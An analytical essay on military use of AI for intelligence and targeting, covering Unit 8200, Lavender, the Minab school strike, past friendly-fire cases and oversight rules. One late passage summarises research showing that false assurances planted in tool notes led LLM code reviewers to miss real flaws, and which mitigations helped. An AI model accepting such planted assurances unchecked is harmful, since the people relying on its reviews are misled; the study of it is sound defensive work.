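Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2020, had predicted that within five years AI could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* summarises a December 2024 Washington Post investigation of what he did next. By the day of the attack, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, double the share ten years earlier. The Post found that this growth came at the expense of traditional roles, including Arabic experts, and that officers who criticised the adoption of AI lost their jobs.

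Engineers' share of a unit can double without anyone else losing a post if the unit grows. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* describes explosive growth in Unit 8200 in recent years. If a unit of 100 people has 30 engineers and hires 75 more, engineers make up 60% of it, and the other 70 people are still there. The Post's account suggests that Unit 8200 did lose language expertise, but the 60% figure doesn't measure how much.

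The software struggled with Arabic slang, such as telling conversations in which Hamas operatives said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, as they often did, from conversations about fruit. An analyst who has listened to the same man for two years might know which he means. Two former senior officers told the Post that reliance on AI was a key reason Israel was unprepared, because the emphasis on technical findings kept analysts' warnings from reaching top commanders. The unit had long allowed junior analysts to go over their superiors' heads with a warning, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* reports that the focus on technology eroded this "culture of warning".

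Analysts did see the attack coming, which is the main difficulty for this account. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) describes a Unit 8200 report, written weeks before the attack, on an exercise in which Hamas rehearsed raids on army posts and villages. The report warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. A sergeant in the unit wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas had practised its invasion plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

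*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) puts most of the blame on leaders. Ministers had given priority to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and officials moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Commanders assumed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza quietly and was too weak for a large attack, and rejected reports to the contrary. Israel's leaders had held on to a similar assumption about Egypt in 1973, when they had no AI to rely on.

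Sources in the Israeli army gave a different version, which fits the Post's argument better. They said that Unit 8200 had failed to draw clear conclusions from its report and had not sent it to the highest-ranking officials. A junior officer in the division guarding Gaza found the document on 1 October and saw its importance, but discussed it only with other junior people. Harding also cites a former member of Unit 8200 who thought the unit had drifted from analysis towards building technology and feeding a shared pool of data. If so, the reorganisation may have made it harder for a warning to reach the top, even though it did not prevent the warning from being written. But the rigid hierarchy that Hanauer and Connell describe, in which officers stifled dissent, especially from female analysts and border sentries, could have had the same effect without any software.

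Leadership failures are the better-supported explanation, because they account for what happened to warnings we know existed. Replacing analysts with software may have made things worse, but the evidence for that comes mostly from anonymous former officers, some of whom may have opposed Sariel's programme from the start. A stronger case for it would need an intercept that the software missed and a dismissed linguist would probably have understood.

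The lieutenant colonel may also have been less foolish than he looks in hindsight. Earlier in 2023, Israeli intelligence had warned of an attack, and none came. According to some reports, Hamas had planned one for the eve of Passover and called it off when it noticed changes in the Israeli army's positions. If so, the first warning was right, but the officers who received it saw only a false alarm.

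Sariel has since resigned, accepting responsibility for the failure. According to the Post's sources, Unit 8200 has stepped up its recruitment of Arabic-speaking analysts, some of whom will evaluate and criticise its AI systems. This is sensible, because a person who does not know the slang cannot tell when software has misread it. The army still uses AI, and relied on it more to find targets as the war went on.

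### The Gospel and Lavender

Before the war, analysts building Israel's list of targets in Gaza had to confirm each one from at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. When the army began running out of listed targets after 7 October, it turned to the Gospel, a system that recommends tunnels, rockets and other infrastructure to strike. Analysts review the recommendations and senior officers approve them. One military source told the Post that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

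In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers, who said a second system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about one in ten of the markings was wrong, yet reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

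One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of one in ten would leave some 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking for a man's voice catches the error when the software has picked out a woman, but not when it has picked out a male relative, a police officer or a man who has inherited a militant's phone.

The army denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of what the software did. The two accounts of the review could both be true, because the officers described what happened on their shifts, which may not have followed the rules. The system's logs could settle how targets were reviewed if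 they recorded how long each reviewer had a file open and which other sources the reviewer consulted.

According to later reporting, people had decided how many civilian deaths the army would accept for each militant before any review began. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said that in 2014 it accepted the death of one civilian for each senior militant. Breaking the Silence, a group that collects soldiers' testimony, says the figure rose in this war to 15 for each low-ranking militant, and the New York Times later reported that it may have been closer to 20. The army maintains that its assessments of civilian harm comply with international law and that its tools have made strikes more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

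Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on militants in their homes, each expected to kill five bystanders, and has misidentified the target in ten of them. If it had identified every target correctly, it would have cancelled those ten strikes and saved about 60 people, the ten men and 50 bystanders. If it had instead set a limit that cut expected bystander deaths from five per strike to one, it would have saved 400. Better software or a longer review could prevent the misidentifications, but only commanders could order the limit.

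Machines can still multiply the effect of a permissive limit by supplying more targets to which it applies, as Steven Feldstein, a military AI researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued to the Post. The deaths in Gaza are poor evidence that reviewers trusted Lavender too much, because many of those deaths could have occurred even if every target had been correctly identified.

The Post also reported that, according to a former senior official, intelligence reports to commanders often did not make clear whether information came from a person or from AI. Another said that "everything was treated as the same" and doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference. Without knowing the source, even a careful commander cannot adjust his trust to it. With the American imagery agency's "machine-generated" labels, he would at least have known when to ask questions.

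### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to Egypt Independent.

Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command, which had run the operation, to investigate. His findings reached the command in April. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor published the findings. By October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections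 at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Outsiders therefore know about the official findings only from people who spoke anonymously.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with its own sources, who described a probable intelligence error on the target list. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

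Analysts had years to correct the entry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances around the school by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play markings in 2018. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, calls the missed note and the unconnected systems the two central failures that investigators found. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been active online for years.

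The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. But judging by the commercial pictures, an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the official image was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it. If it did show the school, newer pictures alone might not have prevented the strike.

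Shortly before the war, the staff lost more chances to find the error. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise the list. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of these teams reviewed the site.

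The same article says that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg lists over-reliance on AI among the causes investigators found, alongside the bad data and the staff cuts.

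This finding is narrower than some headlines suggest. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The false entry was years old, and a planner working with paper files could have copied it too. According to the officials, people wrongly assumed that the software was checking the data. Minab may therefore have been an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of an alarm as a sign that the data were sound.

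The absence of a warning is evidence that a target is sound only if the software would have flagged a problem. Suppose that 20 sites on a list of 1,000 are out of date. If the software flags 16 of them and a planner removes those, four bad targets remain. If it cannot flag outdated sites, all 20 remain. In both cases, the planner sees no warnings on the final list. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir added tools after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version could not do what the staff expected of it, or did it badly. Somebody at Central Command should have known whether the software could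 make these checks, and how well.

Others reject the emphasis on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. An article in Lawfare argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it. Both views fit the investigators' reported finding, since people failed to update the database and people decided how much checking to leave to Maven. The disagreement matters mainly for the remedy. If Albergotti's sources are right, fixing the database would solve most of the problem. If staff also stopped checking because they trusted Maven, they would still miss other kinds of error.

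Outside investigators have focused on the duty to check targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, a finding the White House dismissed. A further check was feasible in terms of labour, since a 15-minute internet search on each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or ten hours' work for 25 people.

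The claim of over-reliance needs some caution because most of the newspaper reports making it, across several countries, go back to Bloomberg's investigation. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, but readers cannot see the evidence those officials saw. Officers who approved the list would have an interest in blaming the software, just as Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. The unpublished report may show whether anyone opened the Minab entry in Maven before the strike, and for how long.

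### Two older cases: Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Military inquiries have published much more about two earlier cases of mistaken identity. In one, a crew trusted a machine's wrong classification, and in the other, a crew acted against correct machine data.

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed the jet's two airmen. On 2 April, Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 jet that it had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

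The British inquiry found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and trust the system. This battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to other units' information about the airspace. Given what the army had taught them about Patriot, it was reasonable for them to believe the screen, and the error lay largely in that training.

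A panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that reviewed Patriot's performance noted that the system's mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know the share of engagements that were mistakes, which was nearly a fifth, or two of eleven.

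The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, later showed that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner's takeoff.

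The Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the plane's height and code correctly but that people had drawn the wrong conclusion. This finding does not go as far as the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew overrode a correct identification. An operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft still at the airport. Investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to interpret what they saw as the threat they feared. The displays added to the problem because it took some effort to see whether a plane was climbing or descending. The case is therefore only partly one of algorithm aversion, since misreading a number is different from rejecting it.

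An order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner's passengers but not the Tornado's crew, who might have been saved by an order to distrust it. An independent assessment of the aircraft could have helped in both cases. The Patriot battery lacked the equipment to get one easily. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, near the *Vincennes*, had been tracking the airliner and had concluded it was no threat, but his assessment did not reach the cruiser's captain in time.

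### From failures to failure rates

These cases show that certain failures can happen, and the older ones show roughly how. We cannot tell from them how often machines mislead people, because we learned of every case through a disaster.

Files on mistaken strikes cannot show whether relying on software made mistakes more likely unless they are compared with records of strikes without mistakes. Suppose investigators examine 20 mistaken strikes and find that staff relied on software in 18. If staff relied on it in 90% of all strikes, mistakes were equally frequent with and without it, as we would expect if the software made no difference. If they relied on it in only half of all strikes, mistakes were nine times as frequent with the software as without it.

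Some mistakes are also easier to find than others. A missile that hits a school leaves witnesses, fragments and grieving parents, while one that hits an empty warehouse because of an equally old database entry is probably recorded as a success. American forces are said to have struck 13,000 targets in Iran. Dividing one known disaster by that number would give an error rate that is far too low, even if Minab were the only strike that killed civilians by mistake, which it was not.

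Successes are just as easy to miss. Last spring an analyst may have taken a hospital off a target list because of a machine's warning, or overruled the machine and spared a bus, and neither event would prompt an inquiry. Successes and mistakes are also easy to miss when people work without software, and a fair comparison would have to include those mistakes. The war in Iran included no group of similar targets that staff prepared without software.

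The Pentagon could estimate the rate of stale entries without waiting for another disaster. It could draw 500 targets at random from the lists it prepared for the Iran war, including targets it never struck. Analysts who had no part in the campaign could then check each one against current images and public sources. If they found ten that should not have been listed, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 4%. They could also check which of those ten had been flagged by Maven and what the staff had done about it.

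## Rules and proposals for oversight by senior leaders

American rules on military AI are strictest for weapons that can select their own targets. They require much less of a general who relies on software for a threat assessment or a plan, even though the general signs the order.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum time for that judgement and does not specify what the commander must know. Whoever authorises a weapon's use must act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

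The directive sets stricter requirements for the people who build and buy the weapons. They must test the weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts, give trained operators a display they can readily understand, and use data sources that staff can audit. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. The officials must repeat both approvals if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

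None of this applies to "systems that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, that exempts software that ranks plans for defending a river. Target recommendations are a harder case, because Maven can take a recommendation from a drone picture to a strike request in the same window. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the directive exempts these recommendations too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

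Under such a definition, replacing Claude inside Maven might have required new approval from three senior officials, and someone would have had to find out how the new model's errors differed from the old one's. The same requirement could delay useful repairs, since developers have revised Maven in 90-day cycles. A planning tool with no connection to a weapon would probably remain exempt.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons, and doubted that 90 days was enough to study the risks. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an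 incident that made the United States lose access to a base. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions rather than rewriting the policy, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

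### Rules for software that advises

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI throughout the national security agencies. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that it directs the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system could meet that requirement and still give every officer in the chain of command the same wrong assessment.

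The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. According to Mondaq's summary, the memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. A general who approved a bad plan after reading only a machine's summary would not have broken any of those rules.

The Pentagon had already decided in January that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The policy leaves more to commanders' judgement but does not in itself give them more time or staff to exercise it.

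The rule that comes closest to addressing over-reliance is in the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to strike. The doctrine was revised in April and is not public. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military must now "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. The doctrine also describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bainbridge's work suggests that people would do this monitoring badly. The doctrine acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

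They also expect AI to corroborate information by comparing target data from several platforms. This works only if the platforms obtained the data independently. At Minab, every system that drew on the main database would have listed the school as a military site. A more promising idea from some targeting experts is to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

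Intelligence analysts have stricter rules about reasoning. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A general would want the same from a machine-made assessment. But an LLM can write a plausible paragraph for each requirement without having weighed the alternatives.

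The agencies also had to warn readers when they circulated analysis based solely on AI output, under a framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces that memorandum and its associated guidance, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Unless another rule has replaced the framework, labels such as NGA's now depend on each agency's own policy.

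International commitments are weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not legally binding but which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train both the people who use military AI and those who approve it to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

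A provisional text from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, would have countries "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. The talks cover only these weapons, which have no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants to ban them, but a ban would not affect software that only ranks plans.

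Japan's first defence policy on AI, from July 2024, covers tools that help commanders make decisions. It calls for human involvement on the grounds that AI's role is to assist human judgement. However, it contains little about how political leaders should use such tools when deciding whether to go to war.

All of these rules need staff to enforce them. Directive 3000.09 relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to set standards for realistic testing and judge whether weapons meet them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm still seems to be in force, since a Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 June lists it among its references. But the department has cut the teams that did much of the work the instruction describes.

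### What is a commander's approval worth?

Kahn and colleagues make the best case that training can keep human oversight effective. They regard automation bias as mainly a problem of human factors and training. Every West Point cadet, including those studying English, learns about military technology and its responsible use, and can expect to rely on it when lives are at stake. If this explains why the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, armies could reduce over-reliance without giving up the software's speed. Trained officers could then use the results of proper testing to judge how much to trust each tool.

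The cadets, however, were checking a picture in front of them, whereas a general may have to notice a good option that the software left out. A course can warn generals about such omissions but can't show them what is missing from a particular plan. A good test record can also make people less watchful, as the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests, and officers who have taken a course may overrate their ability to spot mistakes. Giving trained and untrained staff officers the same flawed plans and counting the flaws each group finds would help show whether training works.

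Critics of current practice argue that speed and volume make human approval a formality. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, a reviewer working alone has 3.6 seconds for each. By signing, she becomes answerable for decisions she has had no chance to examine, and her signature may reassure her superiors that somebody has checked them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which could be true even if that person had only 3.6 seconds to review each one.

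But commanders control much of the volume, because a headquarters does not have to act on everything its software recommends. Even a hasty check can stop some errors. The argument about volume also applies differently to plans, because a general receives them three at a time. He has time to question them unless he accepts a deadline that is too short.

If people cannot examine every recommendation, leaders may do better to set limits beforehand. They would decide what the operation is for, how much civilian harm they will accept, how much evidence a target needs and which tests the software must pass. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit. He told a conference that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP. That confidence has to come largely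 from work done before the battle.

The war in Gaza may support this view. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the army's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. The officers who spoke to +972 would dispute this. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, a stricter threshold would have done more than a slower review.

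Limits are also easy to apply on a large scale. For example, a headquarters could block every target whose latest image is more than a year old until an analyst has rechecked it. Software can enforce this rule on 10,000 targets as easily as on ten. If staff used a seven-year-old image of Minab, the rule would have sent that entry back to an analyst.

But leaders can waive such rules, and senior officers reportedly ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the war with Iran. If leaders set a permissive limit, software will apply it as widely as a strict one. Standing rules also cover only the cases that somebody foresaw. A rule can require every plan to list its assumptions, but it cannot ensure that they are right. Leaders can therefore exercise much of their control over targets at an earlier stage, but somebody still has to examine each plan when it arrives.

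### Three plans and one hour

Suppose the brigade in the woods now looks ready to cross the river. The staff gives the general three plans written by an LLM. All three hold the river, and he has an hour to decide.

The commander should first ask who set the deadline. If the enemy could cross tonight, the deadline is real. If it comes from the staff's timetable, or from a habit of working at the software's speed, he can extend it. Before he looks at the scores, he should also write down what he would do and what would change his mind. This takes five minutes and gives him something to compare with the software's ranking.

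The all-source analyst checks the sources next, because new evidence takes time to arrive. Each plan assumes that the enemy has only one set of bridging equipment, and the software cites five reports for this. She finds that three repeat the same drone sighting, one is a two-week-old satellite picture, and one is the model's own estimate from enemy doctrine. The five reports therefore contain only two observations, neither of which covers the far side of the wood. She puts the chance of a second set at 30%.

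The collection manager can send a drone over the rest of the wood and have an answer in 40 minutes. Suppose the drone has a 70% chance of finding a second set if there is one. If it finds nothing, the chance of a second set falls from 30% to about 11%. If it finds one, all three plans may be useless, and the general may need the alternatives he asked for while the drone was in the air.

To find out whether options are missing, the general should ask the officer who prompted the LLM what she typed. If she asked for ways to hold the river, the model may not have produced a plan for withdrawing to higher ground. A planner who has not seen the three plans could also sketch a rough fourth in fifteen minutes, which could show the general that his list is too short.

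A senior leader should ask for dissent and hear the junior analysts before the intelligence chief speaks. If everyone agrees that the enemy will attack, the leader needs to know whether they reached that view before or after reading the machine's summary.

| What the general must ask | Who can answer | What happens if that person has gone |
|---|---|---|
| How many separate observations support the assessment? | The all-source analyst | He counts citations that may repeat each other |
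| Which wrong assumption would ruin all three plans? | The chief of plans, with engineers and supply officers | He compares scores that share the same mistake |
| What did the request rule out, and which options did the software reject? | The officer who wrote the prompt, with a saved record | He doesn't learn that nobody considered withdrawal |
| Who disagrees, and why? | Junior analysts and staff who have not read the summary | He gets objections written by the model, with nobody to defend them |
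| What could we find out within the hour? | The collection manager | He decides on the evidence already in the system |

The software can help with several of these questions in seconds by tracing repeated reports to a common origin if the records show it, listing assumptions and drafting objections. But it cannot draw on what the linguist remembers about an informant unless somebody wrote it down. If only a software operator remains in the headquarters, the general may spend the hour reading fluent answers from the system he is trying to check.

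If the commander is still unsure when the hour ends, he can give the orders that every sensible plan needs, such as moving fuel and engineers, and hold back the reserve until he knows more. If he has to commit the reserve at once, he might prefer the plan that would fail least badly if a second bridge appeared, even if another plan has a higher score.

A defence minister who has to authorise the operation cannot repeat this review in half an hour, but she can ask the general for the main assumptions, the strongest dissent and the best option he rejected. If he can't supply one of these, she has good reason to send the plan back.

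### How well would the proposed checks work?

Debora Pfaff fears that AI will reduce exchanges between senior and junior analysts. She argues that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it helps frame a problem before the analyst has reached a conclusion. In June 2026 she therefore recommended that agencies record what the AI contributed and which prompts produced it; protect dissent, devil's advocacy and the analysis of alternatives; use several AI models alongside human judgement; teach analysts about AI's limitations; and audit how machine-made judgements led to mistakes.

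Disclosure seems to make readers more careful. The British officials in the CETaS exercise examined results much more closely than usual when they knew an AI had produced them, though they also knew researchers were watching. A label such as NGA's would be more useful with an error rate for that kind of product, because reassuring words alone can mislead readers, as they misled the West Point cadets.

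Prompt records would have answered the general's question about withdrawal. However, an analyst may exchange a hundred messages with a model and then rewrite half its sentences, so nobody could cleanly separate her words from the model's. A commander needs only the limits she gave the model, the options it dropped and the judgements she accepted unchanged. There seems to be no published test of whether such records improve decisions, though they would help an investigator afterwards.

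Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Together, that research and the Everett trial of medical diagnosis make the practice worth adopting. Generals must, however, write their views down, or they may later persuade themselves that they had agreed with the software all along.

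Liu and Gao also cite research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. Citations may therefore help an analyst if there are few enough for her to open them all.

Using a second model as a reviewer is attractive because it costs little. American intelligence researchers have been developing a system that critiques analysts' drafts and suggests evidence they have overlooked. But models, like people, can rely too much on the output of other machines. Liu and Gao gave LLMs computer code to search for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When a false note indicated that the code contained a safety check, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than when the notes about the same code were true. False alarms did much less harm, because the models were more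 likely to check them.

Instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. The most successful one told the models to treat assurances as claims to verify, but the benefit disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. They got better results by adding a separate step in which the model checked each note by itself, then showing it which notes had failed. With this step, one model's accuracy in the presence of false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and might have been chance.

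In the river example, this suggests that the staff should give another model the reports and ask whether they establish that the enemy has only one set of bridging equipment, rather than just asking it to review the plan. The comparison with code is imperfect, because the models had all the code they needed to disprove a false note, whereas reports about the near side of a wood cannot show what is on the far side. Pfaff's proposal to use several models may help with errors that only one of them makes, but not when they all lack the same evidence.

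Human red teams, whose job is to attack a plan or an assessment, can look for missing evidence, but their record is mixed. In 1976 outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power, and the agency revised them. Later evidence showed that Team B had exaggerated the threat in several respects. Israel's military intelligence created a devil's-advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had one when Hamas attacked by surprise in October 2023.

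Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced alternative intelligence. Its head defended criticism of the CIA as healthy, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating evidence to support the administration's policy. A red team therefore has to be free to disagree with both the analysts and the leader it serves. It also needs access to that leader, who can easily ignore a team in a distant office.

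Britain tried to make such challenge routine after its inquiry into the Iraq war. A 2018 defence ministry handbook encourages anyone to question a decision and explains how to do so reasonably, and the ministry set up an office for assessment and challenge in 2022. A junior analyst could use the same procedure to question a machine's recommendation, but whether she does will depend on how the last person who tried was treated. The Unit 8200 sergeant who warned about Hamas wrote her objection without difficulty, but a senior officer dismissed it.

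Teaching people about AI is sensible, but the survey by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that a little knowledge may make some people more willing to follow machine advice. Senior leaders also have little time for courses. Hughes and colleagues recommend short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions that rest on AI-enriched intelligence. Ministers would get these briefings when they need them, but those who overestimate their knowledge are likely to skip them.

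Audits are the best way to find out whether the other checks are working. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes a report after each action on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards would also need to review randomly chosen cases, because many failures go unnoticed. They should be wary of measures that are easy to game. If auditors check how long a reviewer kept a file open, for example, she can leave it open without reading it. Planting errors for reviewers to catch is harder to game if they don't know where the errors are, but someone must remove the errors before anyone acts on them.

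Exercises without AI would show whether a staff can still do the work. The colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill people lose, and nobody has measured the loss among all-source analysts, so it is unclear how often staffs should practise. One working day a month would use about 5% of their time and offset some of the labour the software saves. An exercise also tests whether staff can find paper maps, telephone other units and remember who knows what. If a plans cell cannot produce workable options in the two days that Harrell allows for the full process, the general should doubt whether it can judge the software's plans in an hour.
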